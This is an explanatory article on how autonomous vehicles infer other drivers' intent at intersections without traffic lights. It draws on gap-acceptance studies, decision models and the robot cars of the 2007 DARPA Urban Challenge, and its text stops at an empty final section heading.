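# Inferring driver intent at intersections without traffic lights, and its part in safe autonomous driving

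## Who goes first at an intersection without traffic lights, and what intent means

An unsignalised intersection is a place where roads cross or join without traffic lights. The term covers junctions with stop or give-way signs, junctions with no signs, and the points where driveways meet a road. Drivers settle who goes first by the rules of the road, by local custom and by watching how the other cars move. Usually one driver slows a little, the other keeps going, and both are through within a few seconds.

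A self-driving car has to do the same. It must estimate, from the motion its sensors measure, where another driver is heading and whether that driver will let it go first. Engineers call this inferring driver intent. The problem came into public view in 2007 at the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars among other traffic, held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with no human driver, still face it in 2026.

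### Kinds of intersection and the right of way

Right of way is one road user's legal or customary claim to go before another. Who holds it depends mostly on the signs. Intersections without traffic lights are the most common type in the United States, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) page *About Intersection Safety*. The FHWA divides them into intersections where at least one approach has a stop sign, those where at least one has a yield (give-way) sign, and uncontrolled ones, which have neither and are mostly on very quiet rural or residential roads.

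Right-of-way rules differ in detail from place to place, and California's are a fair example. At an uncontrolled intersection, the vehicle that arrives first goes first. If two arrive together, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right, according to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*. At a T-intersection, the driver on the road that ends instead yields to traffic on the road that continues, under *Vehicle Code section 21800*, as reprinted on the website Public.Law.

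At a four-way stop every driver must halt, and then the same order applies. The driver who arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the right goes first. In the Canadian province of Manitoba, creeping forward is an officially recommended signal as well as a habit. Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook* advises the driver whose turn it is to roll slowly forward to show an intent to proceed.

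A two-way stop has signs on one road only, usually the smaller. The driver facing the sign must stop, yield to any vehicle that has approached on the other road or is so close as to be an "immediate hazard", and keep yielding until it is reasonably safe to move. Once that driver has yielded and starts to enter, the right of way shifts and the approaching drivers must yield, according to Public.Law's *CA Veh Code Section 21802*.

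A give-way sign works much like a stop sign without the compulsory halt: the driver slows, and stops only if traffic on the other road requires it. A driver coming out of a driveway gives way to traffic on the road. There is also a rule that cuts across all these types, for the driver who wants to turn left across oncoming traffic. That driver waits for the oncoming cars, unless they are far enough off. When no signal holds the oncoming traffic back, this is an unprotected left turn. (In countries that drive on the left, the awkward turn is the one to the right.)

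These rules leave a lot to judgement. Two drivers at a four-way stop may each believe they stopped first. "Immediate hazard" is not defined in metres or seconds, so the driver at the stop sign has to decide whether an approaching car is too close, and the driver on the main road has to guess that decision. Drivers also do not always follow the rules.

### Conflict points, gaps and time to contact

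A conflict point is a spot where the paths of two vehicles cross or merge. In their survey *Autonomous Driving Strategies at Intersections*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2021) name the number of conflict points as the main difference between intersections and other stretches of road. They also note that left turns are more likely to end in a collision than right turns or going straight. This is partly because, in a country that drives on the right, a driver turning right out of a side road only has to merge with traffic from the left, while a driver turning left has to cross that traffic and merge with traffic from the right, which requires a gap in both at once.

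To judge whether a gap is long enough, a driver needs some sense of time to contact, which is the distance to an approaching vehicle divided by its closing speed. If a car on the main road is 30 metres from a driver waiting at a stop sign and approaching at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the time to contact is 30 / 10 = 3 seconds. A driver who needs two seconds to clear the conflict point has one second to spare, but a driver in a loaded van who needs four seconds doesn't have enough time. Gap acceptance is the decision that the time before the next car arrives is long enough to go.

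When both vehicles are moving, the useful quantity is the difference between their arrival times at the conflict point. If one car will reach that point in two seconds and the other in three, they will miss each other by one second, which most people would find uncomfortable. Wei and colleagues describe control schemes that change the speed of one or both vehicles when this difference falls below a threshold.

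All of this arithmetic assumes that the approaching car keeps its speed. Whether it will is a question about its driver.

### Crashes at intersections

In 2022, 42,514 people died on US roads, 12,036 of them in crashes at or related to intersections and driveways. FHWA puts 4,204 of those deaths at signalised intersections, which leaves 7,832, or 65 per cent, at places without lights. The share was 67 per cent in 2018. Most intersections have no lights, so the larger toll does not mean that crossing one of them is more dangerous.

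The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has a newer and more detailed breakdown by traffic control in *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*. It counts vehicles involved in crashes, while FHWA counts deaths, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

| Traffic control at the intersection | Vehicles in fatal crashes | Vehicles in injury crashes | Vehicles in all police-reported crashes |
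|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,177 | 235,929 | 668,166 |
| Stop sign | 2,540 | 197,397 | 553,978 |
| Traffic signal | 4,911 | 492,411 | 1,212,244 |
| Other or unknown | 1,301 | 143,012 | 397,191 |
| Total | 12,929 | 1,068,748 | 2,831,580 |

The row "None" probably includes many cars that face no sign because they are on the main road at a two-way stop, as well as cars at truly uncontrolled junctions. The first two rows together make up 52 per cent of the vehicles in fatal crashes but 41 per cent of those in injury crashes. Where drivers faced a stop sign or no control, about 16 vehicles were in fatal crashes for every 1,000 in injury crashes, compared with 10 at signals. Higher speeds on rural roads may account for some of that difference, though the table does not separate rural from urban junctions.

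NHTSA's figures also support the point about left turns. In 2023, single- and two-vehicle crashes that injured someone involved 354,528 vehicles turning left and 86,831 turning right. In fatal crashes, the numbers were 4,039 and 469. These counts cover every kind of road, with and without signals, and NHTSA does not state how many turns of each kind drivers made. Angle collisions, which crossing paths tend to produce, cause more deaths than any other type of collision between motor vehicles, about 8,400 in 2024 according to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash*.

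Total traffic deaths have been falling, from 39,254 in 2024 (NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*) to an estimated 36,640 in 2025 (NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*, 2026).

### What "driver intent" covers

Researchers use "intent" for several different quantities. Route intent is whether a driver means to turn left, turn right or go straight, and it is normally settled before the car reaches the intersection. Yielding intent is whether the driver means to let the other vehicle go first, and it can change within a second. Many methods also estimate traits such as caution or impatience, which last from one intersection to the next. These are not strictly intents, but they affect what the driver will do.

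Mavrogiannis, DeCastro and Srinivasa (2020), in *Implicit Multiagent Coordination at Unsignalized Intersections via Multimodal Inference*, show how these quantities fit together in a model. Each driver has a destination that the others do not know. At each moment the driver chooses the speed and steering, written *u*, that make this sum as small as possible:

*w* · C_d(*u*) + (1 − *w*) · C_c(*u*)

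Here C_d is the cost of the remaining distance, C_c is the cost of a possible collision, and *w* is a number between 0 and 1 for how much this driver cares about progress compared with safety. The others do not know *w* either. The destination corresponds to route intent, and *w* is a trait.

In an invented example, going ahead has a distance cost of 0 and a collision cost of 2, while waiting has a distance cost of 4 and a collision cost of 0. The total cost is then 2(1 − *w*) for going and 4*w* for waiting, so the driver goes if *w* is above one third. An impatient driver with *w* = 0.5 goes, because going has a cost of 1 and waiting has a cost of 2. A cautious driver with *w* = 0.2 waits, because going has a cost of 1.6 and waiting has a cost of 0.8.

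Now suppose the other car stops. Going no longer risks a collision, so the cautious driver goes as well, though neither the driver's character nor destination has changed. Yielding intent depends partly on what the other vehicle does, so an autonomous car that tries to predict whether a driver will yield is also, to some extent, predicting the effect of its own behaviour. Mavrogiannis and colleagues therefore treat the order of crossing as a joint property of all the cars.

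The model assumes that everyone is rational, meaning they want a short path without a collision. It does not cover a driver who has not seen the other car. Such a driver has formed no intention about yielding, but to an observer looks much like a driver who has decided to go first.

### The cues, and which intent each one bears on

Nobody can observe intent directly. What an observer, human or machine, can see is a set of cues.

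| Cue | What it mainly bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed profile (how speed changes on the approach) | Yielding intent; over a longer stretch, caution or impatience | Drivers slow down to turn as well as to yield |
| Braking | Yielding intent | The driver may be braking for a pedestrian or a bump |
| Creeping forward from a stop | Yielding intent: the driver probably means to go | The driver may only want a better view |
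| Lane position | Route intent | Many small roads have one lane for every direction |
| Wheel angle | Route intent | Drivers often turn the wheels late, and other cars can hide them |
| Indicators | Route intent | Drivers forget to switch them on, or off |

Indicators are meant to announce turns, but Mavrogiannis and colleagues consider them too inconsistent to rely on for safety, along with horns, gaze and gestures. They put more weight on motion, such as a driver nearing a busy intersection without having slowed down yet. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025), a survey of methods that treat traffic as a game between drivers, likewise lists creeping and hesitation among the implicit signals that an autonomous car has to interpret.

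The car from the earlier example shows why speed reveals a driver's intent well before position does. The car is 30 metres from the conflict point, travelling at 10 metres per second. If its driver brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it will stop after 25 metres, five metres short of the conflict point. If the driver does nothing, it will reach the conflict point in three seconds. After one second, the car would have 21 metres to go if braking and 20 if not, a difference that is hard to tell from measurement error. But it would be travelling at 8 metres per second if braking and still at 10 if not, which is easier to detect.

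The two kinds of intent can also be hard to tell apart. When you are waiting to turn left and an oncoming car slows down, its driver may be letting you go, preparing to turn into a side street just before the junction, or slowing for a right turn into the road you want. Often you have to infer the other driver's route first, because if the paths of the two cars never meet, it doesn't matter whether the other driver would have yielded.

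### Where intent inference sits in an autonomous vehicle

In principle, cars would not have to guess each other's intentions if they all transmitted them. Wei and colleagues describe schemes in which every vehicle radios its position, speed and intention to a roadside unit, which works out an order and sends it back. An ordinary human-driven car transmits none of this, so an autonomous car in mixed traffic has to infer the driver's intent from what it can observe.

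Most designs do this in roughly the following steps. Detection software finds the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar. Tracking software links these detections into a track for each object, which is a record of its position and velocity over time. The prediction step uses the tracks and a map to forecast where each object will go. The planning step chooses what the car itself should do, and the control step turns that plan into steering, braking and acceleration. The whole chain repeats many times a second. Some newer systems train a single neural network to do several of the steps together.

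Intent inference belongs to the prediction step. It usually outputs a belief, which is a set of probabilities for another driver's possible intents. The vehicle updates these probabilities as it observes more. For example, a belief might assign 0.8 to "will yield" and 0.2 to "will not yield". The planner then decides whether 0.8 is high enough to pull out or whether to wait another half second for better evidence.

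Errors in one step affect the steps after it. If the tracker overestimates the approaching car's speed by 2 metres per second, the error cancels the entire drop in speed from one second of gentle braking, and the prediction step will treat the driver as not slowing. The belief about the driver's intent also depends on the assumptions about how people drive that are built into the prediction step, so braking is good evidence of yielding only if drivers who brake like that usually yield.

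## What studies of human drivers show about their predictability

Researchers have tested assumptions about driver behavior most thoroughly for gap acceptance, because a camera can record the length of each gap in traffic and whether the waiting driver takes it.

### The critical gap

Drivers turning left across oncoming traffic are very predictable when the gap is very short or very long. Ragland, Arroyo and colleagues (2005), in *Gap acceptance for vehicles turning left across on-coming traffic*, filmed five intersections in the San Francisco Bay Area, some of which seem to have had signals that did not stop oncoming traffic for the turn. They timed 833 gaps of 12 seconds or less. No driver took a gap shorter than three seconds, and every driver took the gaps longer than 12. In between, drivers accepted 15 per cent of gaps at 4.1 seconds, half at 6.0 and 85 per cent at 8.6.

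A driver's critical gap is the shortest gap they would accept. Researchers cannot observe it directly, but they can infer a range from the driver's choices. If a driver refuses gaps of three and five seconds and then accepts one of seven, the critical gap is between five and seven seconds. For a group, researchers usually report the average critical gap, or the gap length that drivers are as likely to accept as to refuse.

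Li, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Intersection Gap Acceptance Behavior with Naturalistic Driving Data*, used instruments and cameras in volunteers' cars to estimate the critical gap, roughly the shortest gap in traffic that a driver will accept. Their data cover 466 trips through 60 T-junctions without lights in Washington state and North Carolina, with 270 accepted gaps and 900 refused ones. The estimated critical gap was 5.3 seconds for right turns and 6.2 seconds for left turns.

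They also fitted logistic models, which turn the length of a gap and other facts about the situation into a probability of acceptance. One of these models covers left turns onto main roads with a turning lane down the middle. For a driver with no car queuing ahead, on a main road without pavements, it reduces to:

*z* = −7.16 + 1.133 · *s* − 0.033 · *t*

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *s* is the gap and *t* the time the driver has already waited, both in seconds. If a driver has waited ten seconds and the gap is four seconds, *z* = −7.16 + 4.53 − 0.33 = −2.96, and the probability of acceptance is 5 per cent. If the gap is eight seconds, *z* = 1.57 and the probability is 83 per cent. At 6.6 seconds the probability is 50 per cent, so the model doesn't favour either outcome. An observer most needs a prediction for gaps of about this length.

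The logistic model for all turns correctly classified 87.5 per cent of the 785 gaps between two and 12 seconds. Drivers refused 550 of those gaps, so always guessing "refuse" would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also measured the accuracy on the same gaps they had used to fit the model, so it may be lower on new ones.

Drivers who had just reached the junction were less willing to take the remainder of a gap already under way than to take a fresh gap of the same length. Based on the coefficients, the remainder had to be about 1.3 seconds longer for drivers to be equally likely to take it. Li and colleagues suggest that drivers need the extra time to look around.

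### Differences between drivers and places

The critical gap varies from driver to driver. For left turns, Li and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, which puts about two thirds of drivers between 4.9 and 7.4 seconds. Some drivers would therefore accept a six-second gap that others would reject.

That estimate assumes each driver is consistent, but in 15 of 235 turns the driver took a gap shorter than one they had already refused. Li and colleagues left those turns out of the estimate, so the real spread is probably a little wider.

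Places differ as well. Li and colleagues collected critical gaps from earlier work, and a few of them stand here beside their own results.

| Place and movement | Critical gap (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 60 US T-junctions, left turn from the side road | 6.2 |
| 60 US T-junctions, right turn from the side road | 5.3 |
| US *Highway Capacity Manual*, left turn onto a two-lane road | 7.1 |
| US *Highway Capacity Manual*, right turn onto a two-lane road | 6.2 |
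| Amman, Jordan, outside peak hours | 5.0–5.5 |
| Amman, Jordan, peak hours | 3.1–3.3 |
| Kerala, India, right turn (the one that crosses traffic there) | 2.8–5.1 |

Some of this variation comes from how the critical gap is estimated. Three methods gave 4.9, 5.4 and 5.5 seconds for the same right turns. But the choice of method is unlikely to explain a two-second difference between peak and off-peak traffic in one city, or the gaps drivers accept in Kerala, which few American drivers would consider.

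Even within the Bay Area, the even point, the gap that drivers are as likely to accept as reject, ranged from 5.6 to 7.6 seconds between intersections. The steepness of the curve, which measures how predictable drivers are, also varied. For a gap two seconds longer than the even point, the fitted curve gave about a 94 per cent chance of acceptance at one Berkeley junction, but only 74 per cent at the entrance to a shopping plaza in Pinole.

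Ragland and colleagues could not fit a usable curve to the data from a fifth site, in downtown San Francisco. Many of the oncoming cars there were turning right, and the irregular traffic may have left the waiting drivers unable to predict what those cars would do.

*An invariant may drive the decision to encroach at unsignalized intersections* reports that turning drivers at any one intersection kept nearly the same separation from the approaching car across different scenarios, though the researchers had expected wide variation. The separation differed from one intersection to the next. If this holds up, an autonomous vehicle could gain a lot from records of how people drive at the particular intersection ahead of it.

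### Waiting time

Many traffic engineers think drivers become impatient and accept shorter gaps the longer they wait. Several field studies support this, including one of 2,730 gaps at an unprotected left turn in Virginia. *Disaggregate Gap-Acceptance Model for Unsignalized T-Intersections* (1997) accounts for this by including expected waiting time among the variables it uses to estimate individual drivers' critical gaps.

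The logistic model above suggests the opposite. Its waiting term is negative, so a driver who has waited 40 seconds has a 64 per cent chance of taking the eight-second gap, compared with 83 per cent after ten seconds. Li and colleagues think this is because cautious drivers wait longer in the first place. Suppose drivers are offered gaps of 4, 6, 5.5, 7 and 9 seconds, in that order. A driver who needs five seconds takes the second gap. A driver who needs eight waits for the fifth, so the data for long waits include that driver's refusals of 5.5 and 7 seconds. When the two drivers' decisions are pooled, waiting seems to make drivers choosier, even if each is actually becoming less patient.

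Other parts of the same data do show some impatience. Drivers accepted slightly shorter gaps as they waited longer, but waiting time explained only 4 per cent of the variation. A decision tree, a model that splits cases by yes-or-no questions, linked waits of more than nine seconds with acceptance, though Li and colleagues warn that the trees changed a lot when they reshuffled the data. So a given driver's critical gap probably shrinks with waiting, but it is hard to estimate by how much. To an observer, a long wait is evidence both that the driver is cautious, and so less likely to accept the next gap, and that the driver is losing patience, and so more likely to accept it.

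### Formal and informal rules

Gap studies mostly cover junctions where it is clear who should yield. Where it is less clear, or where drivers ignore the rule, they follow custom instead. One survey asked 1,276 Swedish drivers aged 18 to 74 about ten hypothetical crossings. None of the crossings had a major road, so the law required drivers to yield to traffic from the right at all ten.

Drivers' answers about when they would yield depended on the direction the other car was coming from, as the law intends, but also on the width of the roads and what the other driver was doing. The respondents fell into four groups: those who rarely yielded, those who always did, those who usually followed the priority-to-the-right rule, and those whose answers changed from junction to junction. Drivers were reporting their own behaviour and may have made it sound better than it is. However, observers at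 real junctions have also found more violations where priority to the right applied than where one road had priority over the other.

Drivers who rarely yield are easy to predict once they have been identified. Drivers in the fourth group are harder to predict because they look for cues in the other car's behaviour. When two of them meet at a junction, each may be waiting for the other to make their intentions clear.

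Drivers often fail to yield even under explicit rules. At Swedish cycle crossings with yield signs and markings, drivers did not yield to cyclists in 30 per cent of cases, according to preliminary results in *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings*, a study of 25 crossings for six hours each. Fewer drivers yielded where cars were going faster. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports that 52 of 71 drivers slowed for the pedestrian at a zebra crossing in Munich, and 39 stopped. It also cites a Czech study in which 36 per cent of drivers failed to yield at zebra crossings. These rates show that a sign is weak evidence of what a driver will do, but they don't transfer directly to meetings between two cars, because drivers may take more care with other cars, which can hurt them.

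Rolling stops also make drivers harder to predict. Li and colleagues had to define the start of a turn in two ways, as the moment a driver pulled away from a complete stop or as the moment a driver sped up again after slowing and checking without stopping. An observer who relies on a full stop as the sign of yielding will miss drivers who yield without one.

### Slowing, gestures and eye contact

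Drivers slow down as they approach a junction even when there is nobody to yield to, so slowing is a weaker cue to their intent than it seems. In *Naturalistic Yielding Behavior of Drivers at an Unsignalized Intersection*, Gankhuyag and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) analysed 283 drivers at one junction in Aachen, Germany, from about four hours of overhead recordings. The 211 drivers who met nobody still slowed on average from 8.5 to 5.3 metres per second over 4.6 seconds. The 63 who yielded to pedestrians slowed from 8.0 to 1.3 metres per second over 7.2 seconds.

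Yielding drivers can be recognised by how long they brake, so an observer has to wait to identify them. If both kinds of driver brake evenly, then after two seconds the driver who is not yielding has slowed by 1.4 metres per second and the yielding driver by 1.9, a difference that measurement error can easily hide. The evidence comes from a single junction with a zebra crossing right beside it, but predictors probably have to compare a car's braking with how drivers normally brake at that spot, rather than with constant speed, at other junctions too.

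A car that watches drivers for signals may see few of them. Lee and colleagues stationed observers at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich and recorded 701 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle. No driver sounded the horn, and fewer than 1 per cent flashed their lights. In the 475 cases where observers recorded whether the driver gestured, 19 drivers did, or 4 per cent. About 6 per cent of pedestrians gestured.

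The observers could not tell with any certainty when eye contact had happened, so they removed the box for it from their form after a pilot. Of the pedestrians they questioned afterwards, 27 per cent reported making eye contact to show that they meant to cross, while about half of those in Leeds and Athens had used no information from the driver. Most relied on the vehicle's speed and distance.

Lee and colleagues studied pedestrians on streets where the speed limit was mostly 50 km/h. They expect gestures to be more common at low speeds and in deadlocks, and both conditions apply when two cars arrive together at a four-way stop. Still, their results suggest that an automated car that cannot recognize a wave misses little in ordinary traffic. People look at the vehicle, just as traffic drivers at the 2007 Urban Challenge learned to watch the robots' front wheels.

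### How the decision builds up over time

A logistic curve gives the chance that a driver will go, but not when the driver makes up his or her mind. Psychologists model the timing as evidence accumulation: noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, and then the person acts. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to traffic. Nearly all of them use some version of the drift–diffusion model:

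d*D* = *v* d*t* + *σ* d*W*

*D* is the evidence so far, *v* is the average rate at which it grows (the drift), and *σ* d*W* is random fluctuation. In the simplest case, *D* starts at zero, and the driver goes if *D* reaches +*a* first or decides to wait if it reaches −*a* first. With a constant drift, the probability of going is 1 / (1 + e^(−2*va*/*σ*²)). If the drift grows in proportion to how far the gap exceeds the critical gap, this probability follows the same S-shaped curve as the logistic model.

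In an invented example with *v* = 0.5 per second, *a* = 1 and *σ* = 1, the driver goes in 73 per cent of cases and takes 0.9 seconds to decide, on average. If the same driver is in a hurry, represented by halving the boundary *a* to 0.5, the average decision time falls to a quarter of a second and the chance of going falls to 62 per cent. The hurried driver is harder to predict in this model because the chance of going is closer to 50 per cent.

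At a junction, the evidence changes as the other car approaches. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula modelled left turns across an oncoming car that was four, five or six seconds away, at a distance of 90, 120 or 150 metres. In their model, the decision boundaries move closer together as the time to contact runs out, so a driver with little time left decides on little evidence. The model accounted for both the choices and the response times. They also tested it by leaving out each of the nine combinations of time and distance in turn and predicting the results from the other eight.

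The 17 simulator drivers in *Are you sure?* (2024) took about 0.12 seconds longer to decide to go for each extra second of time to contact. With fixed boundaries, drivers should accept longer gaps faster, because a longer gap is stronger evidence for going. The closing boundaries explain why they instead took longer when more time was available.

Those drivers were also more likely to go when the oncoming car was further away, even at the same time to contact. A car four seconds away is 60 metres off at 15 metres per second and 80 metres off at 20, so at equal time to contact, drivers were more willing to turn in front of the faster car. This habit is dangerous but predictable, and a predictor that uses only time to contact will miss it.

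In several comparisons reviewed by Bontje and colleagues, accumulation models explained response times better than a fixed delay or a simple threshold, but they do not consistently beat other kinds of model. Closing boundaries improve the fit in some studies but not in others. At least seven of the models, including one that Markkula and others published in 2023, add a leak, so that old evidence fades. Most of the publications that estimated parameters pooled all their participants, and most did not test the model on new data. The models explain well how people decide, but researchers have yet to show that they predict what an unfamiliar driver will do at an unfamiliar junction.

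In evidence-accumulation models, a driver has not decided whether to yield until the evidence reaches a boundary, so for a second or so there may be no yielding intent to infer.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020), which covers 200 driver models, separates a driver's physical state, such as position and speed, from the internal state, which consists of goals, habits and a mental picture of the surroundings. Sensors measure only the physical state. The benefit that better sensing could bring depends on which part of the internal state makes the driver hard to predict.

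Some drivers are distracted or wrongly believe that the road is empty, and gap studies cannot distinguish them from bold drivers. Better observation could help. A camera might detect a head bent over a phone, and a car could use its own map and sensors to determine whether a parked van hides it from the other driver. But observation has limits, as the trouble with eye contact shows, and a driver can look straight at a car without noticing it.

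An autonomous vehicle can also learn how drivers differ if it can watch them for long enough. If a driver refuses a six-second gap, for example, that driver's critical gap is probably longer than six seconds. But the vehicle often encounters another driver for only a few seconds and sees no refused gaps, so it has to rely on how people usually behave at that junction. This is partly why researchers have tested how well models trained on recorded traffic predict gap acceptance.

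Changes of mind are different because no sensor can detect a decision that the driver has not yet made, and if the accumulation models are right, that decision is partly random. Better observation can only help detect the change sooner after it happens. Brown and colleagues describe a trade-off in doing this. An estimator that updates a running belief can be slow to drop old evidence when a driver's intention changes, while one that uses only the last few observations is more easily misled by noise.

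The last source of uncertainty is how the other driver reacts to the autonomous car. In a simulator experiment with 19 drivers waiting to turn left, an oncoming automated car changed their decisions when it braked briefly and then returned to its original speed, but not when it briefly sped up. The Swedish drivers who took their cue from the other car would presumably react similarly. Better sensors can't remove this uncertainty, because the other driver's choice depends on something the autonomous car has not done yet. The car needs a model of how people respond to each move it could make, so that it can choose one whose effect is easier to predict.

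## 2007: how the Urban Challenge cars judged when to go

The leading cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge followed fixed rules about whose turn it was to go and about gaps in traffic, with no model of other drivers' intent. On 3 November 2007, they used these rules in traffic with each other.

The Urban Challenge took place on the streets of a disused air force base in Victorville, California. DARPA's earlier races, in 2004 and 2005, had sent driverless cars across the desert without any traffic. Of the 89 teams that entered the Urban Challenge, 11 reached the final, according to *Caroline* (Rauskolb, Berger and colleagues, 2014), which describes the car from the Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany. Each finalist had to drive about 60 miles (97 km) within six hours and obey the California traffic code. A day before the race, DARPA gave the teams a digital map with the lanes and stop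 signs.

All 11 cars were on the course at once, along with about 50 cars driven by people. A chase car followed each robot, and the chase driver could pause the robot or kill its engine by radio. Six robots finished. Boss, from Carnegie Mellon University, won, about 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's Junior, and Virginia Tech's Odin came third. The course had no traffic lights, pedestrians or adversarial drivers, as Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009) note in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, and no cyclists, according to *Autonomous Driving* (2014). Every intersection was therefore unsignalised, and the robots had to predict only other vehicles.

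### Whose turn it was

At intersections where several approaches had stop signs, a car had to work out the order of arrival. Cornell's car, Skynet, tracked when vehicles arrived at each entrance and how fast they were moving, and kept a queue of the vehicles that had precedence over it.

A queue like this only works if the software can tell the vehicles apart. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) describes a case before the race when the software in Talos, MIT's car, failed to do this. Sensor noise made it briefly lose track of a waiting vehicle. When the vehicle reappeared, the software gave it a new identification number and counted it as a new arrival, so Talos went out of turn. The MIT team then stopped classifying objects as vehicles and sorted everything into static and moving obstacles.

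Boss avoided the problem by assigning precedence to stop lines instead of to individual vehicles. Urmson and colleagues describe a polygon around each stop line that extended three metres back along the lane. The software recorded when a front bumper first entered each polygon, and Boss took its turn in that order. The software treated the polygon as occupied for a short time after the bumper disappeared from the sensor data, so a car kept its place if the sensors briefly lost it.

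The software counted cars on Boss's right as arriving half a second earlier than they did, and cars on its left as arriving half a second later, so that Boss would give way to the right when two cars arrived together. A car on the left that stopped 0.3 seconds before Boss would therefore have to wait, even if its driver was sure they had arrived first.

Junior and Talos used simpler rules. Junior had a "critical zone" near each stop sign (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008). If a vehicle was in one of these zones when Junior arrived, Junior waited until the zone was clear or a timer ran out. When Talos arrived, it gave precedence to any large obstacle it found at another entrance. The obstacle lost its precedence if it moved into the intersection, if it disappeared for more than four seconds, or if a timer ran out.

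### Whether the gap was long enough

Turn-taking rules don't help a car cross or join traffic that has no stop sign. In these cases, Talos used time to contact, which is how long an approaching vehicle would take to reach the point where Talos's path met the vehicle's lane. Talos waited if that time was less than nine seconds, according to Leonard, How and colleagues in *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*.

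The team settled on a threshold of nine seconds during the qualifying rounds. It had been eight, but the night before a merging test it rose to 13, partly because a bug fix had an unexpected effect. Gaps of 13 seconds were rare, and Talos completed seven laps in 24 minutes. With a nine-second threshold and software that planned its path while it waited, it completed ten laps in 12 minutes. None of the human drivers filmed in the San Francisco Bay Area rejected a gap longer than 12 seconds, so Talos was more cautious than all of them at 13 seconds, and still more cautious than most at nine.

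In a qualifying test, Junior marked a merging lane as busy based on the speed and proximity of the vehicles in it, and it pulled into eight-second gaps in two-way traffic.

Boss calculated how much time it needed for each manoeuvre:

*T*_required = *T*_action + *T*_delay + *T*_spacing

*T*_action is the time to get through the intersection from a standstill, *T*_delay is the longest delay in Boss's systems, and *T*_spacing is a safety margin of about one second. In an invented example where these are 4, 0.5 and 1 seconds, Boss needs a gap of 5.5 seconds. A car 60 metres away, approaching at 10 metres per second, will arrive in six seconds, so Boss can go. If the car is 50 metres away, it will arrive in five seconds, so Boss has to wait. To allow for errors, the software added one standard deviation to the other car's measured speed, and the gap had to stay open for a full second before Boss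 moved.

### What the rules assumed about other drivers

The gap checks relied on approaching vehicles keeping their speed, and the turn-taking rules relied on each driver going when their turn came and not before. None of the four teams describes estimating how likely another driver was to yield.

The cars allowed for some exceptions to turn order. If nobody moved at an intersection for ten seconds, Boss treated the others as having given up their turn and went ahead at no more than 5 mph (8 km/h). This was a slow, crude way to infer that other drivers intended to yield. Once Boss had started, it could not abort the crossing and relied on its collision avoidance if another car set off at the same time. Junior's software had a state called STOP_FOR_CHEATERS, in which it waited for a car that was moving out of turn at a four-way stop.

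Talos also made a basic guess at route intent. Its software marked a no-go area in front of each moving vehicle, which was longer for faster vehicles. On an ordinary road, this area followed the lane. In an intersection, the software compared the vehicle's direction with the available exits and, if one matched well, extended a second no-go area to that exit. The software guessed only one route per vehicle, without estimating its probability, and made no guess for stopped vehicles.

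Boss predicted where other vehicles would go by extrapolating their motion over short periods and using the road map over longer ones. In one qualifying run, an error in the map's lane shapes led Boss to predict that other cars were about to enter its lane, and it stopped for about 20 seconds.

### The incidents

*Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017) states that rule-based software of this type almost caused an accident at an intersection during the Challenge. But Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots during the race. The table shows six of them, all but the collision between Talos and Skynet.

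| Time into the race | Cars | What happened | Did a robot misread another car's intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 00 min | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet passed a stationary queue and met two oncoming cars | Not mainly |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben moved into a lane where Knight Rider had just stopped | No, but officials misread Ben's |
| 2 h 00 min | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Possibly Caroline |
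| 3 h 00 min | Caroline, Talos | The cars collided in a parking zone | Yes: Talos treated a moving car as a fixed obstacle |
| 4 h 00 min | Odin, Talos | Odin stopped, then both cars went | Yes |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben, Talos | Ben stopped, then both cars went | Yes |

Six of the seven incidents involved a car from MIT or Cornell, the two universities behind the list, and the seventh appeared in the race webcast. Fletcher and colleagues worked from the webcast and the cars' data logs, so they may have missed close calls between other teams' cars. The list is good evidence of how these failures happened, but not of how often they happened or which team's rules were safest.

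In the first incident, Skynet was queued behind Knight Rider, the University of Central Florida's car, which did not appear to be making progress at an intersection. Skynet pulled out to pass. First XAV-250 and then Ben, the University of Pennsylvania's car, turned out of the side road towards it, and DARPA paused the cars to resolve the situation. The rules for passing allowed Skynet to overtake that far back in a queue.

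The second incident began when DARPA paused Knight Rider so that its chase car could catch up. The officials expected Ben to pass in the left lane. But Ben had already checked that there was space on the right and had started to move over, so DARPA had to pause Ben too to prevent a collision. Ben's software could not have predicted the stop from Knight Rider's driving, because the command came by radio.

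In the third incident, Talos's route prediction worked. Talos was going straight when Caroline, coming the other way, turned left in front of it. Talos's software matched Caroline's motion to the nearest exit, found that the predicted path crossed its own, and made an emergency stop. Neither of the MIT team's accounts explains why Caroline turned. Leonard and colleagues say that Talos had paused as it entered the intersection and had just started moving again, so Caroline's software may have treated the pause as a chance to go.

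### When an approaching car stops

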